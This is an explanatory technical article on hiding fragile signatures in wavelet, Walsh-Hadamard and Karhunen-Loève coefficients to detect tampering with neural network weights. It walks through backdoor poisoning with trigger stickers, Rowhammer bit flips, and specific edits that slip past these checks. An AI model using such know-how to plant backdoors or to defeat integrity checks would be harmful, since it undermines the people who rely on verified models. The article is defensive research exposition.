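# Detecting tampering with neural network weights by signatures hidden in transform coefficients

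## The problem: knowing whether a deployed model's weights have changed

Checking a neural network's integrity means establishing whether the network in use is still the one its maker released. A trained network consists largely of numbers, often millions of them, and anyone who can overwrite them can change what the network does, often with no visible loss of accuracy. One family of checks stores a message in the numbers themselves. The maker divides them into blocks, uses a wavelet, Walsh-Hadamard or Karhunen-Loève transform to rewrite each block as a sum of fixed patterns, and hides the message in the low-order digits of the resulting transform coefficients, at places determined by a secret embedding key. Someone with the key can later read the message back. If it is intact, the numbers have probably not changed, but if it is garbled, something has altered them.

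### Weights, and three ways to change them

The numbers in question are the network's weights, or parameters. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i denotes the outputs of layer i, w_i its weight matrix and b_i its offsets, which are also parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the network's answers on example inputs are close to the correct labels. The architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers, normally stays fixed during training, so two networks with the same architecture differ only in their weights. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that ResNet18, a modest image classifier used often in this literature,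 has 11 million weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it changes many weights slightly. People usually do it for innocent reasons, such as saving time and computation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) explain in *BadNets* that training from scratch can take weeks on many processors, while adapting someone else's network to a new task may take a few hours on one. Still, a customer who bought a tested model for a vehicle would want to know if someone had trained it further since the tests.

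Poisoning also changes the weights through the ordinary training algorithm, after an attacker adds examples with wrong labels to the training set. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with falsified images making up 10% of the training set. Vassilev gives a figure of about 0.001% for generative AI, in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two percentages are hard to compare because generative models train on far more data.

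An attacker can also skip training and edit chosen weights by hand, in the model file or in the computer's memory. The best-known way to change memory without write permission is Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), early attacks of this type needed 84 and then 12 flipped bits to plant a hidden behaviour in a small image classifier, and a later one, OneFlip, needed only one bit in the model. The attacks are somewhat harder than these counts suggest. Which bits will flip depends on the individual chip, and a stray flip elsewhere can wreck the network, so *ROBBIN* treats the published attacks as unreliable from one device to the next. *BridgeHammer* (2026) likewise limits the one-bit result to some models. Even so, an integrity check has to account for a change to one weight among millions. When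 and where the check runs also matters, because Rowhammer alters the copy in memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged.

### Why an accuracy test can miss the change

The obvious check, running a model on test data to see whether it still performs well, does not detect a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the network behaves more or less normally.

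Gu and colleagues built the standard example from a detector for US traffic signs, with a dataset of 8,612 images in three classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs). They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, relabelled the copies as speed limits, and trained a network of the same architecture on the genuine and falsified images. They repeated this with a picture of a bomb or a flower as the trigger.

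| Network | Average accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A buyer who measures average accuracy would see 89.3% for the yellow-square network, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and the flower network scores slightly higher than the honestly trained one. The buyer accepts the delivered network F if its accuracy A on a set of held-out images D reaches some target a* (A(F, D) ≥ a*). No image in D carries a yellow square, so the test never exercises the planted behaviour. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit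 sign with 95% confidence.

The attack is easier to detect in the class-by-class figures than in the averages. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs dropped by more than five percentage points with the yellow square and by twelve with the bomb. A buyer who had a clean network for comparison might well have noticed, but few buyers have one. The side effects can also be much smaller. In the digit experiment, where the attacker aimed to turn one chosen digit into another, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

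In the traffic-sign experiment, the attacker is the party who trains the network. With deployed models, the worry is that an outsider alters a good network afterwards, but the effect on accuracy is much the same. Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal (2021), in *DeepiSign*, retrained finished image classifiers on data with a backdoor trigger and found no loss of accuracy. An integrity check cannot catch a dishonest trainer who plants the backdoor before hiding the mark, because the mark will still verify.

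### Vendor, customer and attacker

Abuadbba and colleagues use the usual names from security papers, Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice is the vendor, who trains the model in a place she controls. Bob is the customer, who runs it. Eve is the attacker, who gets access to the model on its way to Bob or on his machines and can write to its weights.

Alice and Bob are assumed to be honest. Only Alice may change the model, so any change by someone else is a breach, even if it is harmless. Bob wants to check the model locally and automatically. A remote checking service would be a single point of failure, and the vendor may no longer have direct access to the model after delivery, as Abuadbba and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

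In the 2024 threat model, Eve can manipulate training data, retrain the network and modify weights directly, but she doesn't have the embedding key, which only authorised checkers hold. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because Bob needs the key to check the weights, so a copy must be somewhere he can access it, perhaps on the same machine whose weights Eve can modify.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

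Cryptography has standard tools for detecting changed data. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256), and changing a single bit of the data changes the fingerprint unpredictably. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the weights and the stored hash can compute a new one. A message authentication code prevents this by mixing a secret key into the fingerprint, so only holders of the key can make or check a valid code. Since Alice and Bob share the key, however, Bob could forge Alice's code. A digital signature avoids this problem because Alice makes it with a private key that she never shares, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

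Designers of hidden marks wanted the signature inside the model because, as Abuadbba and colleagues argued, a separate signature has to be distributed and securely stored on its own, and someone can lose it or deliberately remove it.

"Signature" is a loose term here. In both DeepiSign schemes, the vendor hides a mark made up of a message, such as facts about the model's origin and training, followed by a hash of that message. The same secret is used to hide and read the mark, so there is no private and public key pair. The hash covers only the hidden message, whereas if Alice hashed the model file, the hash would cover all the weights. The check therefore detects a change to the weights only if the change disturbs the places where the message and hash are hidden.

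### Fragile and robust watermarks

A watermark is a mark embedded in the object it protects. Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu, in *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform*, give the usual definitions, which come from work on digital images. A robust watermark should survive attempts to remove it, so that an owner can still point to it in a stolen copy. A fragile watermark should break at the smallest modification, which reveals that the object has changed. Semi-fragile watermarks tolerate light processing, such as mild compression, but break under heavier changes.

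Most watermarks for neural networks have been robust ones, for proving ownership. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) proposes a recent example, NeuralMark, which is a useful contrast to watermarks for detecting tampering. The owner hashes a secret key into a string of 256 bits, uses that string to select some of the weights, and averages the selected weights in groups. Training then pushes the averages towards values from which the owner can recover the 256 bits using the key. Averaging makes the watermark more robust because small shifts in individual weights tend to cancel out.

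To test this, Yao and colleagues retrained marked networks on a different dataset for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They used two architectures and four pairs of datasets, once adjusting all the weights and once adjusting only the watermarked layer and the final classifying layer. They recovered all 256 bits of the watermark correctly in every case, including one in which a network trained to sort images into ten categories was retrained to sort them into a hundred.

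This is an excellent result for an owner pursuing a thief, but it would be useless to Bob, because a NeuralMark watermark can stay intact through a hundred epochs of somebody else's training. The ownership check also tolerates more errors than an integrity check. Yao and colleagues accept a claim of ownership when at least 88.28% of the bits match, so up to thirty of the 256 can be wrong. They chose this level because, under their assumptions, a forger has less than one chance in 2^128 of reaching it. An integrity check of the DeepiSign type compares a message with its hash and fails if a single bit of either is wrong.

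Fragile marks were first used to authenticate images. Botta and colleagues describe a 1997 scheme by Yeung and Mintzer in which each pixel carries one bit of a hidden black-and-white picture. A secret lookup table translates pixel values into bits, and the embedder changes each pixel by the least amount that makes the table return the right bit. To authenticate the image, the checker runs its pixels through the same table. Errors in the hidden picture show where someone has tampered with the image. Botta and colleagues instead hid the mark in the coefficients of a Karhunen-Loève transform derived from a secret key image.

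The step to neural networks took another two decades. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) dates ownership watermarks for networks to 2017 and the integrity problem to work by He and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2018 and published in 2019. He and colleagues looked for inputs whose outputs change noticeably when the weights change slightly, without hiding anything in the weights. In 2020 Guan and colleagues hid a hash of the model in its own parameters. The transform schemes followed in 2021, when Botta and colleagues applied the Karhunen-Loève idea to network weights and DeepiSign did the same with wavelets.

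Methods for hiding signatures in images did not transfer automatically to neural network weights. Abuadbba and colleagues note that people don't mind a few slightly greyer pixels, whereas small changes to weights can alter which neurons fire and so reduce accuracy. This led to interest in transform coefficients, some of which have little effect on the weights rebuilt from them.

### How checkers read the result

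The usual measure of damage to a mark is the bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that the checker reads back wrongly. If the vendor hid n bits m_1, …, m_n and the checker retrieves r_1, …, r_n, then

bit error rate = (number of positions i where r_i ≠ m_i) / n

A bit error rate of 0% means that the mark is intact, while a rate near 50% means that nothing of the message is left, because a random bit agrees with the original half the time. In forgery tests on NeuralMark, Yao and colleagues compared randomly made watermarks with the one in a marked network and found that 48.56% of the bits matched on one dataset and 49.41% on another.

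Computing the rate requires the original message, which researchers in a laboratory have. A customer who holds only the embedding key can still recompute the hash of the retrieved message and compare it with the retrieved hash, but this shows only whether something has changed, not how much.

All of this assumes that the checker can read the model's weights, which makes it a white-box check. A black-box check uses only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. It is the only option for a customer who rents a model in the cloud and never receives the weights, which Gao and colleagues give as the typical case for black-box checking. Bob, who runs the model on his own machines, can do either. Marks in transform coefficients require a white-box check because the checker must recompute the coefficients from the weights.

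## How a signature is hidden in wavelet and Walsh-Hadamard coefficients

To hide a mark, Alice takes a block of n weights w and multiplies it by a fixed n × n matrix T. She alters some low-order digits of the resulting coefficients c and then multiplies by the inverse matrix to turn them back into weights:

c = Tw, c becomes c′, w′ = T⁻¹c′

Each coefficient measures how strongly one fixed pattern is present in the block. There are as many coefficients as weights, and the inverse transform recovers the block exactly. Bob multiplies the weights he has by the same T and reads the digits from the resulting coefficients.

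The transform is used to spread changes out. Each coefficient depends on many weights, so changing any of those weights can alter a bit hidden in the coefficient. If Alice hid bits directly in the weights, she would need one in every weight, and as Abuadbba and colleagues point out, an altered weight would still show the right bit about half the time. Spreading also helps preserve the network's accuracy, because a change to one coefficient becomes a much smaller change to each of many weights. In their 2024 paper's plots of 10,000 weights, flipping ten bits in the weights themselves visibly distorts the plot, while flipping ten bits in the coefficients has little effect.

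The plots make the benefit look larger than it is. The transforms in both DeepiSign schemes are orthogonal, which means that they preserve the sum of squares:

Σ(Δw)² = Σ(Δc)²

A change of a given size therefore adds the same total squared error wherever Alice makes it. The transform reduces the largest individual errors but not the total, which stays small because Alice changes only low-order digits.

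### Wavelet sub-bands

The simplest wavelet filter, the Haar filter, takes neighbouring numbers in pairs and replaces each pair x, y with a sum, (x + y)/√2, and a difference, (x − y)/√2. The sums form a sequence half as long as the original that captures its slow changes, and the differences form another that captures its fast ones. Engineers call these sequences low-frequency and high-frequency sub-bands. A wavelet packet decomposition applies the same filter to every sub-band at each level, so there are four sub-bands after two levels and 2⁵ = 32 after five.

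DeepiSign uses a slightly longer filter called db2, from a family that bears the name of the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies. It combines four neighbouring numbers at a time:

low = 0.483x₁ + 0.837x₂ + 0.224x₃ − 0.129x₄

high = −0.129x₁ − 0.224x₂ + 0.837x₃ − 0.483x₄

The filter then moves along two places and repeats the calculation. The four multipliers in the high-frequency formula add up to zero, so its output is zero wherever the input is constant, and it is also zero wherever the input rises or falls steadily. After five levels, each coefficient depends on 94 consecutive weights.

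### DeepiSign: two bits in each chosen coefficient

In the 2021 scheme of Abuadbba and colleagues, Alice marks one layer at a time:

1. She rearranges the layer's weights into a plain sequence and transforms 4,000 to 12,000 of them at a time.
2. She applies five levels of the db2 filter, which gives 32 sub-bands. A group of 8,000 weights would produce 250 coefficients in each.
3. She leaves sub-bands 1 to 16 alone. In the usual ordering, these are the lower half of the frequencies.
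4. She takes coefficients from sub-bands 17 to 32, adds 1 to each, multiplies by 10,000 and keeps the whole number. A coefficient of −0.0213 becomes 0.9787 and then 9,787.
5. She replaces the last two binary digits of that number with two bits of the mark. In binary, 9,787 ends in 11, so hiding the bits 01 turns it into 9,785.
6. She divides by 10,000, subtracts 1 (which gives −0.0215), runs the wavelet transform backwards and returns the weights to their places in the layer.

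Adding 1 makes every coefficient above −1 positive, so Alice doesn't need a way to write negative numbers in binary. Replacing two binary digits changes the integer by at most 3, which is 0.0003 in the coefficient, and discarding the remaining decimals adds an error of less than 0.0001. She hides 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte, in each layer. Half the coefficients are available and each holds two bits, so a layer can hold one bit per weight and needs at least 8,192 weights for the full kilobyte.

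The practice of leaving the low frequencies unmarked comes from image watermarking. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the low-frequency sub-bands hold most of what the eye sees. Neighbouring weights often have little in common, so a layer's low-frequency sub-bands need not matter more than its high-frequency ones. Leaving them unmarked also means that some tampering goes undetected. Sub-bands 17 to 32 are all computed from the first high-frequency output, which is zero for a constant input. If Eve added the same amount to every weight in a layer, these sub-bands would not change and the mark would still verify. A hash of the weights would catch this, though few attackers would want to make such a crude change.

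A fixed number of bits per layer also leaves most of a large layer unprotected. At two bits per coefficient, 8,192 bits occupy 4,096 coefficients. Each coefficient depends on 94 weights, so the mark can depend on at most about 385,000 weights. The largest layers of ResNet18 have about 2.36 million, so more than four-fifths of their weights would not affect any marked coefficient, and Eve could alter them without changing the mark. A better key would not remove this limit, because it follows from the length of the filter and the size of the mark.

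### The Walsh-Hadamard transform

For DeepiSign-G, their 2024 scheme, Abuadbba and colleagues replaced wavelets with the Walsh-Hadamard transform. It rewrites a block of 2^m numbers as a sum of rectangular waves, patterns that jump between +1 and −1. Its matrix H_m has a recursive definition, which *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) gives in this form, with a semicolon separating the upper half of the matrix from the lower:

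H_0 = 1

H_m = (1/√2) × (H_{m−1}, H_{m−1} ; H_{m−1}, −H_{m−1})

The minus sign makes the rows differ. Without it, every row would be identical, every coefficient would be the same sum, and nobody could recover the weights. Thanks to the factor 1/√2, the matrix is its own inverse, so Alice can use one routine in both directions. Applying the recursion twice gives the matrix for four numbers:

H_2 = ½ × (1, 1, 1, 1 ; 1, −1, 1, −1 ; 1, 1, −1, −1 ; 1, −1, −1, 1)

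For two numbers, the Walsh-Hadamard transform is the Haar sum and difference. For longer blocks, it is computed by repeatedly splitting every sub-band with the Haar filter until each contains a single coefficient. The two schemes therefore use related transforms, but DeepiSign-G carries out the full split, so every coefficient depends on every weight in the block. If Eve changes one weight by δ, each of the n coefficients changes by ±δ/√n.

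The Walsh-Hadamard transform is also popular for compressing large models because it spreads a large value over many entries. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, but works badly when a few numbers are far larger than the rest. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* uses the transform to spread out these outliers, and *ButterflyQuant* (2025) describes Hadamard matrices as the de facto choice for quantization methods of this kind. In DeepiSign-G, the transform spreads Eve's change in the same way.

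### Why the authors changed transform

Abuadbba and colleagues say they replaced the wavelet transform with the Walsh-Hadamard transform to increase capacity and reduce computation. The wavelet scheme could not use half the coefficients, which they attribute to constraints of the wavelet tree. They describe all the Walsh-Hadamard coefficients as usable in one passage, but only up to 90% in another, where they exclude some of the highest frequencies. Even 90% leaves about 9.9 million usable coefficients in ResNet18. The reason for excluding high frequencies is unclear, because DeepiSign-G shuffles the weights before transforming them, so their order within a block has no meaning.

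Capacity was not a pressing limit in practice. At 8,192 bits per layer, DeepiSign could hide up to about 147,000 bits in an 18-layer network. In the authors' configuration, DeepiSign-G hides about 110,000 bits in ResNet18. Extra capacity is still useful because, as the authors also note, it gives Eve more places to search.

On cost, the fast Walsh-Hadamard transform is certainly cheap. Multiplying a block by H_m directly takes on the order of n² operations. According to *ConvRot* (2025), the fast version reduces this to the order of n log n. It works by adding and subtracting pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For the four weights (0.12, −0.05, 0.03, 0.08), the first stage takes sums and differences within each pair:

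(0.07, 0.17, 0.11, −0.05)

The second stage combines the two pairs:

(0.18, 0.12, −0.04, 0.22)

Dividing by 2 gives the coefficients (0.09, 0.06, −0.02, 0.11). A block of 2,048 weights needs 11 stages, with 22,528 additions and subtractions in total, while the direct method needs about 4.2 million multiplications.

The reported complexity of the earlier wavelet tree is on the order of n², but the standard algorithm is much faster. Each level of the db2 filter takes four multiplications per coefficient, so five levels take 20 per weight, however long the sequence is. Wavelets don't inherently require quadratic time, though the earlier code may well have been slow and its tree may have used a lot of storage.

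A stronger argument for switching from wavelets to the Walsh-Hadamard transform is that each coefficient covers more weights. A coefficient in the wavelet scheme can reflect changes to only 94 weights, while one in a Walsh-Hadamard block of 2,048 weights depends on all of them. Marking a few coefficients is therefore enough to make the whole block sensitive to changes.

### One bit hidden in four weights

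The four weights above are enough to follow a hidden bit from start to finish. Written out with the rows of H_2, their coefficients are:

c₁ = (0.12 − 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.08)/2 = 0.09

c₂ = (0.12 + 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.08)/2 = 0.06

c₃ = (0.12 − 0.05 − 0.03 − 0.08)/2 = −0.02

c₄ = (0.12 + 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.08)/2 = 0.11

Alice multiplies these by 10⁴ and gets the integers 900, 600, −200 and 1100. She wants to hide a 1 in the lowest binary digit of the first. An even number has a 0 there, so she changes 900 to 901. Dividing by 10⁴ gives c₁ = 0.0901, and applying H_2 again adds 0.00005 to every weight:

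(0.12005, −0.04995, 0.03005, 0.08005)

Bob transforms these weights, multiplies by 10⁴, finds 901 and reads a 1.

Now suppose Eve adds some amount to the third weight before Bob looks. The first two coefficients each increase by half that amount, and the last two each decrease by half that amount.

| Added to the third weight | Shift of each coefficient, in units of 0.0001 | First coefficient | Bit Bob reads |
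|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 901 | 1 |
| 0.0102 | 51 | 952 | 0 |
| 0.0100 | 50 | 951 | 1 |
| 0.0096 | 48 | 949 | 1 |

Adding 0.0102 flips the hidden bit, so Bob notices the change, but adding 0.0100 shifts the coefficient by an even number of units, so the bit stays the same and he misses it. About half of all possible shifts are even, so a single hidden bit can't reliably detect tampering, even if Eve knows nothing about the mark.

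Hiding more bits helps Alice detect tampering, and using several binary places reveals changes that a single place would miss. When Eve adds 0.0100, all four coefficients shift by 50 units. Because 50 is even, a bit hidden in the lowest place of each coefficient would stay the same, but a bit in the second-lowest place would flip because 50 is not a multiple of 4.

Even so, some changes go undetected. Adding 0.0096 to one weight shifts each of the four coefficients by 48 units. Because 48 is a multiple of 16, their lowest four binary digits stay the same, and a signature hidden in those digits can't reveal the change, however many bits it uses. A change to a single weight is easily missed in this way because it moves every coefficient by the same amount, up or down, so that amount only has to be a multiple of 16. Changes to several weights can be missed too. Adding 0.0096 to both the third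 and the fourth weight shifts two coefficients by 96 units, also a multiple of 16, and leaves the other two unchanged. Retraining is much less likely to go undetected, because it moves nearly all the weights by different amounts and the shifts vary from one coefficient to the next.

### DeepiSign-G: keyed blocks and keyed hiding places

DeepiSign-G applies the same procedure to an entire network. In the version that Abuadbba and colleagues tested, Alice joins the weights of all the layers into one list, so the layers' shapes no longer matter and the method works for text models as well as image classifiers. She then divides the list into blocks of 2,048 weights. The transform needs blocks whose length is a power of two, so any leftover weights go into smaller blocks that are as large as possible. A network with exactly 11 million weights would fill 5,371 blocks and leave 192 weights, which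 would go into a block of 128 and a block of 64.

The embedding key supplies three seeds for a random-number generator. The first seed scatters the small blocks among the large ones, so that they don't always come last. The second determines which weights go into which block and in what order. If Eve overwrites a run of adjacent weights, such as those leading to one output of a classifier, the changes end up in many blocks. Even if she knows the algorithm and the block size, she can't compute the right coefficients without the key, because she doesn't know which weights belong together. The third seed determines where in the coefficients each bit of the mark goes.

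A block size of 2,048 is a compromise. In a larger block, a change to one weight has a weaker effect on each coefficient, because it is scaled by 1/√n, which is 1/2 for a block of four but about 1/45 for a block of 2,048. Larger blocks also take slightly more computation per weight to transform. In a very small block, a change reaches few coefficients, so Alice would have to hide bits in a larger share of them.

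After transforming each block, Alice converts the coefficients to integers by multiplying them by 10^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. DeepiSign-G sets d separately for each block so that the largest coefficient keeps five significant figures. If that coefficient is just under 0.01, then d = 7 turns it into an integer just under 100,000. DeepiSign's fixed multiplier of 10,000 would not suit every network, because weights vary greatly in size between models. A coefficient whose first non-zero digit is in the seventh decimal place, for example, would round to zero.

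One large coefficient can reduce the precision of all the others in its block. The first row of the Walsh-Hadamard matrix consists entirely of ones, and *ConvRot* warns that this can amplify outliers in quantization. If 2,048 weights average 0.001, the first coefficient is about 0.045, even if most of the weights are much smaller. The whole block then uses a smaller d, so its small coefficients keep fewer significant digits.

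Alice now writes the mark into the lowest four binary digits of the integers. With n_p weights and l usable digits in each coefficient, the number of possible places is

n_p × l

which comes to 44 million for a network of 11 million weights and four digits. The third seed assigns each bit of the mark to a block, a coefficient within that block and one of the four digits. No two bits may share a place. The authors used only about 1% of the coefficients, or roughly 20 in a full block, and found by experiment that this was sensitive enough. A block of 64 holds less than one hidden bit on average, so some of the few leftover weights may have no protection at all.

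The method makes its random choices with the Mersenne Twister, an ordinary random-number generator not designed for cryptography. It was chosen to test the idea, and according to the paper, a more sophisticated algorithm could replace it.

Finally, Alice divides each integer by its block's 10^d, applies the Walsh-Hadamard transform again, undoes the shuffle and restores the layers to their original shapes. The network has the same architecture and number of weights as before, and it runs without special software.

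The changes are far smaller than in the 2021 scheme. Flipping the highest of the four digits changes a coefficient by 8 units, which at d = 7 is 0.0000008. Spread over 2,048 weights, that is less than 0.00000002 per weight. Rounding the coefficients to integers disturbs the weights by a similar amount, because rounding affects every coefficient, while the mark occupies only 1% of them.

### Why the bits survive storage

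Neural network software commonly stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which holds about seven significant decimal digits. Saving the marked weights therefore rounds nearly all of them slightly, and the hidden bits have to survive this rounding even when nobody tampers with the model.

The signature bits survive storage because Alice hides them in integers with only five significant figures, which leaves a margin for rounding error. In the four-weight example, storing a weight changes it by less than 0.00000001. When Bob recomputes the first coefficient and multiplies it by 10⁴, he may get, say, 901.00003 instead of 901, but rounding to the nearest whole number removes the error. He must round rather than cut off the decimals, since 900.99997 would otherwise become 900 and give the wrong bit.

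The margin is narrower for a full DeepiSign-G block but still adequate. Take a block of 2,048 weights, all smaller than 0.015, with d = 7. One unit is then 10⁻⁷. The gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers in this range is at most 2⁻³⁰, so storage changes each weight by no more than half of that, about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the worst case, all 2,048 errors push a coefficient in the same direction:

2,048 × 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ / √2,048 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁸

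This worst-case error is about a fifth of a unit, and Bob reads the wrong integer only if the error reaches half a unit. In practice, most of the errors cancel, so the total is much smaller. Alice can't simply keep more digits, because with two more significant figures the same worst case would be about 21 units, which could change any of the four digits. Abuadbba and colleagues likewise say the usable precision depends on the number format, and they consider five figures reasonable for 32-bit weights.

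A 16-bit format leaves no such margin. The usual half-precision format has 13 fewer bits of precision, so its rounding errors are about 8,000 times as large. For weights near 0.003 and d = 7, a typical coefficient would be off by five or six units, which is enough to scramble the lower digits even if nobody has attacked the model.

The tolerance that protects the mark from rounding also lets very small edits go undetected. In the same kind of block, a change to a single weight must exceed about 0.0000023 to move any coefficient by half a unit. For a weight near 0.003, Eve could flip any one of the 14 lowest bits in its 32-bit representation without affecting the integers Bob reads. A flip that small is unlikely to matter to the network's behaviour, but the scheme does not meet its design requirement of detecting every modification, and a hash of the stored weights would detect this one.

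### Reading the mark and checking the hash

Bob repeats Alice's steps up to the point where she wrote the bits. He joins the layers, uses the key to rebuild the blocks, transforms them, scales and rounds the coefficients, and reads the digits at the positions specified by the key. For a network of 11 million weights, the transforms take about 121 million additions and subtractions, which is little work for an ordinary processor.

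The verifier has to use the same d as Alice in every block. If he recomputes d from the largest coefficient, there is a small risk of a false alarm, because embedding could push a coefficient from just below a power of ten to just above it, which would change d and garble every bit in the block. Alice can rule this out by reading the mark back herself before she releases the model.

Bob now has a string of bits consisting of a message s followed by a hash h. Alice computed the hash from the message alone:

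h = H(s)

where H is the hash function. If the two parts Bob retrieved still satisfy this equation, he accepts the model. Because the hash travels with the message, he doesn't need a separate copy of either. Alice can also include a hash of the training data in the message.

The hash does not depend on the weights, so if Alice hid the same message in two different networks, the hidden hash would be the same in both. In the four-weight example, Eve's addition of 0.0100 changed a weight by a third of its value but left the hidden bit intact. A message made of such bits would still match its hash, and a longer or stronger hash would not detect the change either.

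The hash alone does not prevent forgery. If Eve learned where the message is hidden, she could alter the model and embed a new message with a valid hash, so Bob's only protection is the secrecy of the key.

Alice would get a much stronger check by hiding a hash of the weights themselves, but writing the hash into the weights would change them and therefore their hash. She would instead have to compute the hash from only part of the data and write it into the rest.

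## Other ways of binding a signature to the weights

Storing a hash of the weights in those same weights changes them, so Bob's check would fail even if nobody had tampered with the model. Alice could search for weights that contain their own hash, but with a 256-bit hash she would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

The simplest method is to reserve space in the weights for a hash. Alice sets the lowest bit of 256 weights to zero, hashes the whole model and writes the hash into those bits. To check the model, Bob copies the hash out, sets the bits back to zero, hashes the model again and compares the two hashes. They won't match if anyone has changed either the reserved bits or the rest of the model. If Alice uses a message authentication code instead of a plain hash, Eve can't compute a new one without the key. For a network of 11 million 32-bit weights, this check covers all 352 million bits, uses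 256 of them and needs no transform.

This method works well, but Bob can't use a single hash to locate the damage or undo it, which is one reason some schemes are more complicated. Another is that some designers didn't want to alter the weights permanently, even in the lowest bits. They made the embedding reversible, so the hash could be computed from the original weights in full. Both DeepiSign schemes avoid the circularity by hiding a message that doesn't depend on the weights.

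Such a message needs something else to tie it to the weights. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mark that sets the lowest bit of every weight to 1. Retraining would change many of these bits, but Eve could set them all back to 1 afterwards. The paper also considers replacing the lower 16 bits of each weight with a copy of the upper 16. Eve could then change both halves to match, and if only one half changed, Bob couldn't tell which was right.

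### NeuNAC and the Karhunen-Loève transform

The Walsh-Hadamard transform in DeepiSign-G is public, and the key determines which weights go into which block. *NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) instead hides the mark in coefficients of a secret transform. The scheme is designed for safety-critical systems such as autonomous driving and surveillance. It grew out of a method for greyscale images, which *Karhunen-Loève transform for Fragile Watermarking* (Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu, 2012) describes step by step.

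The Karhunen-Loève transform has no fixed matrix. Its user computes one from a set of data. In the image scheme, Alice chooses a secret picture, cuts it into blocks of n × n pixels and treats each block as a list f of n² numbers. She computes the average block m and the covariance matrix

C = E[(f − m)(f − m)ᵀ]

where E means the average over all blocks. The entry in row i and column j of C measures how strongly pixels i and j vary together. Alice then finds the eigenvectors of C, the directions along which the blocks vary without correlation, and sorts them so that those with the greatest spread come first. They form the rows of a matrix B, which transforms any block x of the image she wants to protect:

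y = B(x − m)

x = B⁻¹y + m

People normally use this transform for compression, and derive B from the data they are compressing so that a few coefficients carry most of the information. Here B comes from a different picture, which is kept secret so that Eve can't compute the coefficients. Botta and colleagues concede that a key could generate a random basis instead, but they prefer a picture because its patterns resemble those of other images, which makes it easier to choose coefficients that barely affect what people see. This advantage has no obvious counterpart in a neural network.

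The hidden bits depend on both the secret picture and the image being marked. Pixels at fixed places in the secret picture point to two pixels in the image. The values of those two pixels point back to a series of pixels in the secret picture, which Alice hashes repeatedly with SHA-256 to produce as many bits as she needs. This helps stop Eve from pasting in a block from another image marked with the same key. It also works around the circularity problem on a small scale, because Alice leaves the two pixels unchanged when she embeds the mark. If Eve alters one of them, Bob will expect an entirely different mark, so he will almost certainly detect the tampering but won't know where it is.

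Alice hides each bit in a chosen binary place of a coefficient, much as in DeepiSign. The difficulty comes when she turns the coefficients back into pixels, which must be whole numbers. Take a block of just two pixels, 100 and 54, with m equal to zero and a secret basis whose first coefficient is

y₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 112.4

This rounds to 112, an even number, so the lowest bit is 0. To hide a 1, Alice raises the coefficient to 113 and inverts the transform, which gives 100.48 and 54.36. Both pixels round back to their old values, so the hidden bit is lost. If she instead adds 1 to the first pixel, the coefficient becomes 113.2, which rounds to 113, and the bit survives.

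Alice can try every small change to two pixels, but 64 pixels with seven options each (from −3 to +3) give about 10⁵⁴ combinations. Botta and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 100 candidate sets of changes and scores each by a weighted sum of the mark's bit error rate and the mean squared change to the pixels. Lower scores are better, and the weighting favours candidates that preserve every hidden bit. The algorithm picks pairs at random, selects the better of each pair as a parent, and swaps sections between parents to make new candidates. It also makes random alterations with a probability of 5%, and keeps the best 10% of each generation for the next. The search runs for at most 500 generations and can end without a solution.

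The changes to an image are tiny. In the journal version, Botta and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio above 53 decibels, or a typical error of less than 0.6 of a grey level on a scale from 0 to 255. Only embedding needs the slow search. To verify an image, Bob derives B and the expected bits from the secret picture, transforms the blocks and compares their bits with the expected ones. If a bit is wrong, he knows that its block has changed.

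NeuNAC uses blocks of weights instead of blocks of pixels. According to the survey of fragile watermarks by Gao and colleagues, each block's coefficients hold a digest of information from the model's blocks. The genetic algorithm sets the lowest bits of the weights so that the coefficients have the right values. A digest that covers only the higher bits therefore stays valid after embedding. As with images, Bob can tell which block was tampered with, but he can't repair it.

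The survey also reports that NeuNAC did not reach 100% detection, and calls this a serious weakness in a method that can read the weights directly. Two of the survey's three authors had already made this criticism in their 2023 paper presenting a competing scheme. Neither paper gives a miss rate, and the criticism comes from one group, without independent confirmation.

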